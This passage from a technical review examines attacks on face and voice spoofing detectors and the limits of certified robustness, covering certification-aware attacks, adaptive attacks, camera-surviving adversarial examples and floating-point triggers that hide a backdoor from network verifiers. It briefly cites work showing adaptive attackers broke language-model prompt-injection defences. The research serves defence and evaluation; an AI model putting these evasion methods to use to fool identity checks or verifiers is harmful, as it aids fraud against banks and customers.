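| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10 the attacked pictures had larger radii at every noise level, so a filter that rejected small radii would have accepted them more often than unaltered ones. On ImageNet the attacked pictures had larger radii only at the lowest noise level, and the difference was tiny. The researchers tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet picture, and a full search might have found larger radii. Even at σ = 1, where the attacked ImageNet pictures had much smaller radii on average, their radii overlapped a lot with those of unaltered pictures, so a filter strict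 enough to stop most attacks would also have rejected many unaltered pictures.

The attack also worked on networks whose developers had trained them for interval bound propagation. Eight large CIFAR-10 networks, certified for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, gave a correct and certified label to 46% of unaltered pictures on average. They gave a wrong and certified label to 50% of attacked ones. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text puts the second figure at roughly 15%, which doesn't match.)

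None of these certificates was false. If a picture and its attacked version have different labels, their certified regions can't overlap, because a picture in both regions would have two labels. A picture with a certified radius of 0.47 and an attacked version with a radius of 0.65 must therefore be at least 1.12 apart. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of that size, spread evenly, is about five brightness levels out of 255 per value, which is easy to overlook.

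In their position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate bounds the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different label, but the label of the original input may already be wrong. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class 75% of the votes. If a spoofing detector always gave "genuine" 75% of the votes, the smoothing formula with σ = 0.5 would give every face, photo and mask a certified radius of 0.34.

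They accept that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller radii, but call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. The CIFAR-10 results show how it can fail. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial that favours certification, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) agree that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness. To certify correctness, a system would need access to the true answer when it makes the prediction, and they know of no method that comes close.

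### How published radii help attackers

Certificates can also tell an attacker where to search. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses them in two stages:

1. At the current picture, the certificate gives a distance within which the label can't change. The attacker jumps just beyond that distance, in the direction that most reduces the winning class's lead, and repeats this until the label changes.
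2. The picture with the wrong label has a certificate too. The attacker can move almost that far back towards the original without losing the wrong label. Repeating this step makes the change smaller and harder to notice.

The group compared the attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes many small steps, among other methods. With σ = 0.5, the results were:

| Image set | Attack | Success rate | Median length of change | Time per picture |
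|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Certification-aware | 91% | 0.83 | 0.5 s |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.2 s |
| ImageNet | Certification-aware | 63% | 1.14 | 4.5 s |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.5 s |

The medians cover only successful attacks. The new attack succeeded less often on ImageNet, so its advantage there may come partly from failing on the harder pictures, which the median then leaves out. The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairer because the success rates were almost equal, and the new attack's changes were about 10% shorter. All of these changes were longer than the certified radius, so the attack didn't break any certificates.

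Withholding the radius is not enough to stop this attack, because anyone who knows σ and the vote shares can recalculate it. Even a rough estimate of σ helps the attacker. The group therefore recommends releasing only the predicted class, much as a biometric system can hide its match scores to prevent hill climbing. This would make the attack harder for someone who can only query the system, but an attacker with a copy of the model can still calculate the certificates.

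### What a certificate guarantees against a bounded attacker

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove that certificates help against an attacker who can change an input by at most *ε*. Suppose the system checks every incoming picture and refuses to answer unless it can certify a radius of at least *ε*. If the attacker made the picture by changing an original by at most *ε*, the original lies inside the certified region, so the change did not alter the label.

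For example, a fraudster might add faint noise to a stolen photo and inject it into a bank's app. If the detector certifies the noisy photo as genuine and the noise is within the certified radius, the detector would also have accepted the photo without noise. The certificate rules out the noise as the cause of the mistake, but the fraudster still gets into the account.

Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for attackers who are known to stay within *ε*. The Shadow Attack gets around it by making changes larger than *ε*. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about which attackers an operator should expect.

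Refusing uncertified inputs also turns away some honest users. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes detectors that flag suspicious inputs and can certify detection within a radius the operator declares. On one CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, a detector wrongly flagged 4.0% of clean pictures at a declared radius of 0.05, 7.6% at 0.1 and 32.2% at 0.5. On another model, the fully certified version wrongly flagged 35–41% at 0.5, while two detectors based on certified radii wrongly flagged 86% and 96%. The fully certified version is clearly better than those two, but a bank that can tolerate a BPCER of at most 1% couldn't use any of these settings. Mangal and colleagues add that an attacker can cause refusals to make a system less useful.

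### Distances between spoofs and genuine inputs

Certified regions are very small compared with the differences between a forgery and a genuine picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If every value changes by an amount *b*, the Euclidean length of the change is *b* × √150,528, or about 388*b*. The radius of 1.16 from the smoothing example therefore allows an even change of only about 0.003 per value, less than one brightness level. Other changes are much longer:

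| Change to the picture | Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| Every value changes by 0.003 | 1.16 |
| Every value changes by one brightness level (1/255) | 1.52 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.73 |
| Every value changes by 0.05 | 19.4 |
| Every value changes by 0.1 | 38.8 |

Switching on a lamp might shift brightness by 0.1, which is 33 times the certified radius. A printed photo whose pixel values typically differed from those of a live selfie by just 0.05 would be about 17 times the radius away. The detector may still reject the photo, but the certificate around the selfie provides no evidence either way.

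A larger radius wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose an attacker replaces an area of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the picture, with content that typically differs from the original by 0.25 per value. That change has a length of about 39, almost the same as the brightness shift. A region large enough to include the harmless brightness shift would also include pictures with another person's eyes, nose and mouth. No detector or matcher should give the same answer for all of these pictures.

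### Translating a radius into another measure

The size of the guarantee also depends on how the developer measures change. Besides the Euclidean length, researchers often use the largest change to any one value or the sum of all the changes. These are examples of *p*-norms, with *p* = 2 for Euclidean length, infinity for the largest change and 1 for the sum. Cullen and colleagues show how to translate between them. For a picture with *d* values, a certificate with radius *r* in the *p*-norm guarantees protection in the *q*-norm only up to:

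min(*d*^(1/*q* − 1/*p*), 1) × *r*

For a Euclidean certificate and an attacker with a limit on each value, *p* is 2 and 1/*q* is 0, so the guarantee is *r*/√*d*, which gives the 0.003 above. In the other direction, a certificate for changes of up to 2/255 per value covers a change with a Euclidean length of 3.04 if it is spread evenly across the values. But it covers all changes only up to a length of 2/255, or about 0.008, because an attacker might put the whole change into one value.

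Cullen and colleagues say that an attacker who can use a different norm can negate a certificate. But under their formula some protection always remains, though for large images it may be too little to matter.

### Certifying more realistic changes

Mangal and colleagues reply that methods for certifying resistance to small changes can also work for some large ones. Rotating a picture may change its pixel values greatly, but the rotation depends on one number, the angle. Developers can limit the angle and certify resistance to every rotation within that limit. A brightness shift also depends on one number, so a certificate could cover every shift between −0.1 and 0.1 without covering the swapped face.

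The same approach doesn't work for masks, because nobody has a formula for all the pictures that a mask could produce. A second model could judge whether two pictures look alike, but Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker might fool both models at once. They conclude that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general. This is a reason to study simple distances, which at least allow proofs.

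Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within *ε*, provided that the original inputs resemble the test data and inputs with different true labels are at least 2*ε* apart. Spoofing can violate both conditions. A criminal may use a new kind of mask that does not resemble the test data, and an injected recording of a real customer can match a genuine selfie in every pixel. The distance between the recording and the selfie is then zero, and no detector that uses only the pixels can distinguish them.

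*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which proposes a certified training method, also notes that high certified accuracy at one radius doesn't generally guarantee resistance to other kinds of change, or to the same change when the inputs differ greatly from the test data. Certified accuracy can be unstable even on familiar data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks trained with different random seeds. Their certified robustness varied much more than their accuracy, and networks that did better than average on one test set didn't always do so on a second.

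### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Because computers round the results of arithmetic, a network's output can depend on the order in which the program adds numbers. To find out how this affects proofs, Szász and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which a network only adds known numbers.

In interval arithmetic, a verifier rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up after each addition. Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting interval always contains the exact sum. It also contains the lowest or highest result that the deployed program can produce if the verifier adds the numbers in the order that gives that result. But if the program may add in any order, they prove that a verifier using the wrong order can miss a possible output. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find the lowest result, and the group suspects that finding it is NP-hard in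 general. These proofs also apply to the more refined methods in common use, because on a plain sum those methods reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it.

For example, in single precision, a common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the program starts with 2²⁴ instead, it loses every 1 to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that adds from left to right calculates an interval containing only 512, so it misses the 0.

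The group used sums like this as triggers in a network that recognises handwritten digits. When a sum gave an unexpected result, it switched on a hidden part of the network that changed its predictions. The network was right on 98.11% of test pictures normally and 0.11% when the trigger fired. One trigger depended on whether the computer used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Another depended on the order of additions, which can change with the number of pictures processed together. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, that network scored 0.11% on pictures processed one at a time and 98.11% on batches of ten.

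Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test pictures. Every configuration missed the number-format trigger and the trigger with 512 ones. All ten caught the easiest order-based trigger. Four also caught one of medium difficulty, but the group attributes those four detections to luck.

These networks were sabotaged, so the results show what a malicious supplier could hide, not how often ordinary networks fail. The trigger with 512 ones didn't fire in any of the eight environments the group tried. Still, a bank that buys a detector from a contractor has reason to care about malicious suppliers, and a detector inside a phone app runs on many kinds of processor.

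### Rounding in ordinary networks

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether rounding also undermines certificates for ordinary networks. The certifier used exact arithmetic and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly a network's output can change. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search of the certified test pictures found no false certificates at the radii researchers normally use for these models, from 0.141 to 0.3.

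Murray then tampered with the digit classifier's weights, adding a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. For 24 of those, Murray found a picture within the certified radius that got a different label. The same kind of tampering produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued. The search could have missed other false certificates.

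Murray also provides a check that requires the winning class to have a larger lead than a standard Lipschitz check does, to allow for rounding error at any input in the region. It takes milliseconds per image and rejects every certificate that the searches had refuted. On most models it reduces certified accuracy only slightly. The largest loss was on CIFAR-10, and measuring the network at higher precision recovered most of it. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it. The program handles only fully connected networks with ReLU neurons, a simpler design than most image models use.

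Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another possible remedy. A fixed-point program stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding whole multiples is exact, so the order doesn't matter as long as the totals fit in memory. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit that a verifier can account for. The group didn't build such a system. They also suggest making the deployed program add in one fixed order and having the verifier follow the same order and rounding rules. Either way, the proof then applies only to that deployment.

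Certifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found two in the code of a published certifier, as well as a flaw caused by rounding. One bug miscalculated the Lipschitz constant of networks with small weights, which someone could exploit to publish a model that appeared far more robust than it was. The researchers wrote a replacement and formally verified its code, which rules out all three faults. Brau and colleagues describe a related weakness in several certifiers, which estimate the Lipschitz constant by a method that approaches the true value from below. If the method stops too early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius too large. A method that approaches from above avoids this.

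### The case for certification

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that certification research has had little clear effect in practice and that few developers use certified defences. Their main argument for continuing is that certificates end the contest between attackers and defenders within the stated region, because a valid certificate also holds against attacks not yet invented.

They also regard resistance to tiny changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. If noise that no person can see makes a model label a panda as a gibbon, the model must be relying on patterns that have nothing to do with pandas. In identity checks, this resistance matters most against injection attacks, where the fraudster controls every pixel that reaches the model.

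Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can help even if the security it provides is incomplete, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other defences and turn certification into "security theater". They compare this to privacy guarantees, which they say could turn into advertising if the developers of private systems become less open. They give no example of a robustness certificate misleading an operator. The risk is plausible, especially when laboratories also issue certificates for the same products, but its size is unknown.

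Researchers also dispute whether certified models must be less accurate. Mangal and colleagues cite a proof that, if inputs with different labels are far enough apart, some function is accurate, robust and easy to certify with a Lipschitz check. The proof doesn't show how to train such a model, and certified models still make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than uncertified ones.

Brau and colleagues report progress with networks whose design limits their Lipschitz constant. An input can be certified in a single run of such a network, so a service could check every input as it arrives. More training data also helps, but with diminishing returns. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data adds about 5% to certified accuracy. The approach doesn't yet suit transformers, which some recent spoofing detectors use, because the standard attention layer has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have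 built modified attention layers that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

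## Experiments with adversarial examples against spoofing detectors

Few spoofing detectors have mathematical certificates, so most evidence about how well they resist optimised attacks comes from experiments. Researchers take forgeries that a detector usually catches, alter them with an attack algorithm and count how many then pass. If few pass, the detector may be robust, or the attack may have been weak.

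### How an attack experiment works

As before, let *d*(*x*) be the detector's score for a forged picture *x*, *s*(*x*, *r*) the matcher's similarity score against the victim's portrait *r*, and *b* the matcher's threshold. An impostor looks for a change *δ* that solves this problem:

minimise *d*(*x* + *δ*), with *s*(*x* + *δ*, *r*) ≥ *b* and ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The detector must classify the altered picture as genuine, and the picture must still match the victim. Researchers choose the limit *ε* on the size of the change, and this limit makes experiments comparable.

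Many experiments attack only the detector or only the matcher, which makes the attack look easier than it would be on a full system. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2024) notes that spoofing detectors catch many adversarial examples aimed at matchers, and presents an attack on both models at once. An adversarial example built for one model will often fool another, according to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026), but Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019) state in *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain* that this seldom works between models with different tasks. That can help an impostor who starts from the victim's photo, because noise designed for the detector usually leaves the matcher's decision unchanged.

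Researchers must also decide what the attacker knows. Xu and colleagues tried a black-box attack in which the attacker sees only the detector's score. On a public set of face recordings, a single query raised one detector's APCER, the share of forgeries it accepted, from 11.18% to 36.11%. The lower figure is the baseline with no added noise, so the noise accounts for only the increase of about 25 percentage points.

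### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attack algorithm written before a defence existed may fail against it for trivial reasons. Suppose a service adds random noise to its scores so that an attacker can't tell which changes to a picture help. A standard attack may fail, but an attacker who knows about the noise can submit the same picture many times and average the scores. Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker tailors it to a known defence in this way.

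Many published defences have failed such tests. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, that Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on "obfuscated gradients", and that Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences. Attackers use a model's gradient to find small input changes that increase its error. Obfuscating the gradient makes these changes harder to find but doesn't remove the errors, so an attacker who can estimate the gradient another way can still exploit them.

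A defence that seems to do better against a stronger attacker is a warning sign. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if he succeeds less often, his algorithm has probably got stuck while searching for an attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this "hardness inversion" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and found it in several papers.

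Recent work has adopted adaptive testing unevenly. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) showed that the leading defence against attackers who query a model for its scores was still vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and proposed a replacement. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) ran two adaptive attacks on each defence and reported the result of the more damaging one. This is like taking the highest APCER across attack species, and it has the same limitation, because a third attack might do more damage than either.

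*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed one patch defence, SAC, while another, PAD, resisted them. It also rates highly random defences as relatively robust, partly because the randomness makes an adaptive attack hard to train. That difficulty is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because it may come from the attack algorithm, as it did with obfuscated gradients.

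Developers of language models have had to relearn that defences need testing against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers, some of them human, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences, and argues that such defences are tested less well than image classifiers were a decade earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats non-adaptive tests only as a baseline, because a real attacker who knows the defence will probably optimise against it.

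### Which attackers are realistic

A defence can survive every adaptive attack within *ε* and still be useless if real attackers don't respect the limit. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty defence papers used much the same rules: the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system whose attacker would have to keep his changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. In the cases they did find plausible, he has more freedom:

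- A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.
- A banned person entering a guarded building can wear any disguise that the guards take for a bare face.
- A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop or refilm it, as long as viewers can still follow the fight.

Attackers often have an easier method than an adversarial example. Someone who must get past both a camera and a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to printed glasses that fool only the camera. A vandal can knock a stop sign over instead of computing a sticker for it. To pass the bank's selfie check, an attacker has to fool only the software, as with the stolen phone, unless an employee reviews the pictures and must be fooled too, like the guard at the building.

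To show how narrow a defence can be, the group tested the best one then available for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks within its limit. They changed only background pixels, by any amount, so a person could still read every digit. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, needed a median of six queries to find an error.

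*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tests an attack that generates faces against face matchers trained to resist noise and against a matcher by Paik and colleagues, which is certified to keep the same decision when changes to the input are below a certain size. A score-guided attack used for comparison succeeded with changes whose average Euclidean length reached 9, far beyond the usual limits.

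Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unmodified input and hopes that the model will get it wrong. Many defences against small changes to the input increase ordinary errors, which makes this attack easier. A bank could therefore be worse off with a detector that resists faint noise but accepts more printed photos.

Co-author Ian Goodfellow states in the paper that he disagrees with part of this argument. He thinks the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. In his view, developers should weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attackers to be present. In one example, a model trained to resist attacks was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

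Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, partly defend the older rules, which restrict attackers to small changes. They regard resistance to such changes as necessary but not sufficient, and say that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. They value the rules because they let researchers compare methods and search for the worst case automatically. They worry that progress becomes harder to measure once the attacker has no clear limits.

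Both arguments apply to spoofing. A fraudster who injects a deepfake can add faint noise to it, though the noise doesn't need to be faint. If he holds up a mask instead, a limit on pixel changes hardly constrains him.

### Attacks that survive the camera

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a picture, so the detector receives a photograph of that picture. This recapture blurs and distorts the adversarial noise. It also adds traces of the screen or paper, which the detector uses to identify spoofs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an adversarial example could still fool the detector after recapture.

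They attacked a chain of three models that found the face, identified it and checked it for spoofing. They had trained the spoofing detector on pictures taken in their own laboratory, and it classified 93% of test pictures correctly. They made 160 spoof pictures of nine people, and the detector caught all of them when they were shown on a screen. They then altered the pictures with five standard attacks and with their own, which optimised the noise to work on average across many simulated distortions of angle, colour and brightness. They displayed the altered pictures on a monitor in front of a phone.

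| Attack | Success when fed directly to the detector | Success through the phone, against all three models |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard attacks, stronger noise | 77–100% | 27–42% |
| Five standard attacks, weaker noise | 86–100% | 9–28% |
| Camera-aware attack, stronger noise | 100% | 82.5% |
| Camera-aware attack, weaker noise | 100% | 75% |

The standard attacks were much less dangerous in physical tests than digital tests alone would have indicated, but an attacker who plans for the camera is more dangerous than those physical results indicate. The spoofing detector caused at least 93% of the camera-aware attack's failures, so the noise rarely stopped the matcher from recognising the victim.

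Zhang and colleagues also calculated the chance of getting in within three tries. If *N* pictures of a victim are available and *F* of them fail, an attacker who picks three at random succeeds at least once with probability:

1 − [*F*(*F* − 1)(*F* − 2)] / [*N*(*N* − 1)(*N* − 2)]

For the hardest victim, 12 of 20 pictures with the stronger noise failed, which gives 81%. The average over the nine people was 97% for the stronger noise and 96% for the weaker.

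The conditions favoured the attacker, who had full knowledge of the detector, a phone of the same model as the target's, and access to the laboratory where the group had collected the training pictures. The system also accepted still pictures, so it did not require a blink or a turn of the head. The experiment shows that recapture is not a reliable defence, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against a commercial product whose detector the attacker has never seen.

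Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could bypass the camera wouldn't need adversarial examples, because he could inject the victim's original photo.

*Ghost Attack* (2026) alters the light between the face and the camera using Pepper's ghost, an old theatre trick that makes a reflection appear to float in the scene. The attack used consumer electronics and had a high success rate against five open-source face matchers. It could also fool spoofing detectors and detectors of morphs (blends of two people's faces) at the same time, though its success varied between models. The accompanying data set covers 100 people and lets others test all three kinds of model on the same pictures.

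### AdvFAS, a defence for face spoofing detectors

Before building AdvFAS, Chen and colleagues attacked three published spoofing detectors, including HRFP, which had won a contest for detecting realistic masks. Success rates ranged from 72% to 100% across five attack methods and two data sets. HRFP's ability to detect ordinary masks gave it little protection.

AdvFAS adds a second output, the corrector, to a detector. The detector gives a score *f*(*x*) near 1 for a genuine face, the corrector gives a number *g*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and the final score is *f*(*x*) × *g*(*x*). The corrector learns to give a number near 0 when the detector wrongly accepts a forgery. An attacker therefore has to raise the detector's score without lowering the corrector's.

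Chen and colleagues prove that the final score separates right answers from wrong ones if the corrector's error is small enough, but nothing guarantees that the error stays small on a new attack. The proof also covers genuine faces that the detector wrongly rejected, but the design cannot correct those rejections because it multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1, which never raises it.

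The group compared AdvFAS with adversarial training, the usual defence, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. These are the results for one network, ResNet-18, under the standard PGD attack:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy on perturbed forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 5.6% |
| Adversarial training, limit 16/255 | 22.3% | 100% |
| AdvFAS | 90.3% | 98.0% |

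They then designed four adaptive attacks that targeted the detector and the corrector together. The average of the accuracies on unaltered pictures and perturbed forgeries stayed at 70% or more. This average understates the attacks' effect, because they don't touch the unaltered pictures. If accuracy on those was about 90%, an average of 70% means that about half of the perturbed forgeries passed.

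The AdvFAS defence had mixed results in a physical test. On pictures of a mask with printed adversarial glasses, a kind of attack included in its training, AdvFAS classified 88% correctly, compared with 20% for an ordinary detector. But when volunteers wore three-dimensional masks and patches designed to fool a face matcher, AdvFAS caught only 78%, compared with 93% for the ordinary detector.

Two searches in December 2026 found no independent test of AdvFAS. Many other defences failed only when outsiders attacked them, so the 70% figure is best read as an upper limit on how well AdvFAS would perform against a determined attacker.

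### Whether training against noise helps with ordinary spoofs

Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that standard adversarial training, which teaches a detector to resist added noise, does not help it catch ordinary spoofs, which have no added noise. The training reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures in every comparison with an ordinarily trained detector, by at least about 7 points. For PatchNet, a detector that analyses small regions of the face, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 74.2% at a noise limit of 8/255.

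Some of the trained detectors seem to have stopped distinguishing real faces from fake ones. On the WMCA data set, three detectors with different designs or training methods scored exactly 79.27% on unaltered pictures, and a dozen others scored between 20.7% and 22.3%. Probably one class makes up 79.27% of the test and the other 20.73%, and these detectors gave almost every unaltered picture the same answer. If so, a detector with 21% accuracy got at most about a quarter of the larger class right.

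The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for genuine faces and spoofs, so it is unclear which class the detectors got wrong more often. They would be useless to a bank if they classified nearly everything as forged and so rejected real customers, or if they had learned to treat noise as the only sign of a forgery and so accepted printed photos.

AdvFAS did not consistently improve accuracy on unaltered pictures. The change ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 6, depending on the network, data set and attack used in training. Slides from The Alan Turing Institute describe a test of two networks on both tasks, with 1,200 spoof images, 455 genuine images and adversarial noise of up to 8/255. The most useful comparison would be the APCER for each ordinary species before and after training against noise, with both detectors set to the same BPCER.

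### Detectors of generated images

Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, an earlier paper on the image-certification system described above, attacked six detectors that classify pictures as real or generated. The test used 1,000 pictures of each kind and changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. The best detector, D3, fell from 83.90% accuracy to 1.75%. Splitting the figures shows what happened to each kind of picture:

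| D3's errors | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures passed as real | 26.4% | 97.6% |
| Real pictures called generated | 5.8% | 98.9% |

The first row matters most to a bank, because a customer has no reason to add noise to her own selfie. The second row would matter to a newspaper, because someone could use the same method to discredit a genuine photograph by circulating an altered copy.

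The attack reduced the accuracy of the other five detectors to between 0% and 0.1%, but they had scored only 37% to 52% before it, on a test where guessing would give 50%. Two of them had each caught only one of 1,000 generated pictures. Ordinary generated images already got past these detectors, so an attacker would have had no reason to compute any noise.

Hashmi and colleagues' own system held up much better under the same noise, but the comparison isn't quite even. To attack their system, they had to work backwards through an approximation of a long image-generation process, whereas the other detectors are ordinary classifiers. The noise may have had little effect partly because the approximation guided the attack poorly, and an outside group with a better approximation might do more damage.

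### Voice authentication

A telephone bank's voice check also combines two models, a spoofing detector and a speaker verifier. Kassis and Hengartner (2023), in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, optimised synthetic speech against both at once. They altered the waveform itself, because a change made only to the features computed from it may not correspond to any sound an attacker could play. Their black-box success rate reached 93.57% in the best case, and they also carried out an attack over a telephone network.

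Cloned voices can already pass some speaker verifiers without optimisation, so the added noise mainly serves to fool the spoofing detector. Researchers have since included adversarial attacks in the ASVspoof 5 challenge recordings, which lets many teams test their detectors on the same attacks. The recordings are fixed, however, so testing on them doesn't replace testing against an attacker who studies a new defence and adapts to it.

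### Interactive challenges against live face swaps

An attacker using live face-swap software can follow instructions such as "turn left" or "cover your mouth", but doing so may produce visible faults in the swapped face. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this in 108 live sessions with six volunteers. Each volunteer recorded six genuine sessions and twelve attacks, six with each of two public tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. The attacks reached the system through a virtual camera and impersonated 24 people in all.

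In each session, the participant held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions. A passive detector, which the group had not trained on either tool, scored the video throughout. The group evaluated the detector by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher forgery score than a randomly chosen genuine session. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

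The detector's AUC was 0.878 on the still segments and 0.988 when it averaged its scores over all the actions. Some of that gain may come from having more video to average. A control in which people held still for as long as the actions took would settle the question, but the experiment didn't include one. Results for single actions were less clear:

| Instruction | AUC, DeepFaceLive | AUC, FaceFusion |
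|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Do two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Asking the user to cover part of the face made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect than when the user held still, the opposite of the intended effect. This was the only difference from holding still whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. FaceFusion was running with an option that keeps hands in front of the swapped face, which may explain the result, but the group didn't test it without that option. With eight comparisons and only six people, the difference could still be due to chance.

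If the explanation is right, this is a small example of attackers adapting. A study of older face-swap software found that covering the face was an effective challenge, but newer software can handle it. An operator would have to retest each challenge as the tools change.

Attackers also took longer to complete the actions for all six volunteers, by a median of one second, and average response time alone detected attacks with an AUC of 0.732. Much of that delay may come from the face-swap software and the virtual camera, so an attacker with faster equipment might reduce it.

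The full system, which combined the detectors with checks that the user had completed each action, passed 2 of 72 attacks and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions. This gives an APCER of 2.8% and a BPCER of 11.1%. If the attacks were independent, the 95% upper bound on the APCER would be about 8.5%, but the uncertainty is larger because the same six people took part in repeated sessions. The group discarded sessions that ran out of time and did not count them, so the figures leave out attackers whom the time limit stopped and any honest users who were too slow.

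Nobody in this experiment added adversarial noise to the face swap. The passive detector is a neural network similar to those that failed under faint noise in the image tests, so its score of 0.988 applies only to people using public tools unmodified. An attacker who wanted to add noise would have to compute it fast enough for live video, or find one pattern that works on every frame.

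## Benchmarks built from recorded attacks

A benchmark is a fixed collection of genuine and forged recordings, each labelled with the right answer. Developers run their detectors on the same files, so differences in score come from the detectors rather than the attacks. Testing another detector on existing recordings takes little work, so a benchmark can include far more attacks than a live experiment. ASVspoof 5, a voice benchmark, has 542,086 forged recordings in its main test, whereas the live face-swap experiment had 72 attacks. But recordings that one team made with one set of equipment share features that have nothing to do with forgery, and a detector can learn to rely on those instead.

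### Training and testing on the same collection

Developers usually train a detector on part of a collection and test it on the rest. This prevents the detector from scoring well just by memorising pictures, but both parts come from the same cameras, rooms and attack instruments. In the Replay-Attack collection, every forged face is on an iPhone 3GS, a first-generation iPad or a colour laser print, and a MacBook webcam filmed them all. A detector can score well by recognising those screens and that printer. In 3DMAD, a collection of mask attacks, the first two recording sessions contain only genuine faces and the third contains only masks, which a single operator presented. A detector could therefore also separate masks from genuine faces using anything else that changed between the sessions, such as the light.

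In *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025), Kuznetsov, Frontoni and colleagues trained four networks on five collections: Replay-Attack, 3DMAD, a set with six custom silicone masks, a set of black-and-white prints, and their own set of videos replayed on screens. Half the pictures in each collection were attacks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data | Test data | Average accuracy |
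|---|---|---|
| One collection | Unused part of the same collection | 99% |
| One collection | A different collection | 52% |
| All five collections | Unused parts of the same five | 93% to 99.9%, depending on the network |

A detector that was almost perfect on its own collection was thus little better than a coin toss on another. Accuracy ranged from 70% for the best transfer to 34.8% for the worst, where the learned cues pointed the wrong way more often than not. The errors leaned towards letting attackers in, with APCERs of up to 76% and low BPCERs. (The paper calls such detectors "overly conservative", which is the wrong way round.)

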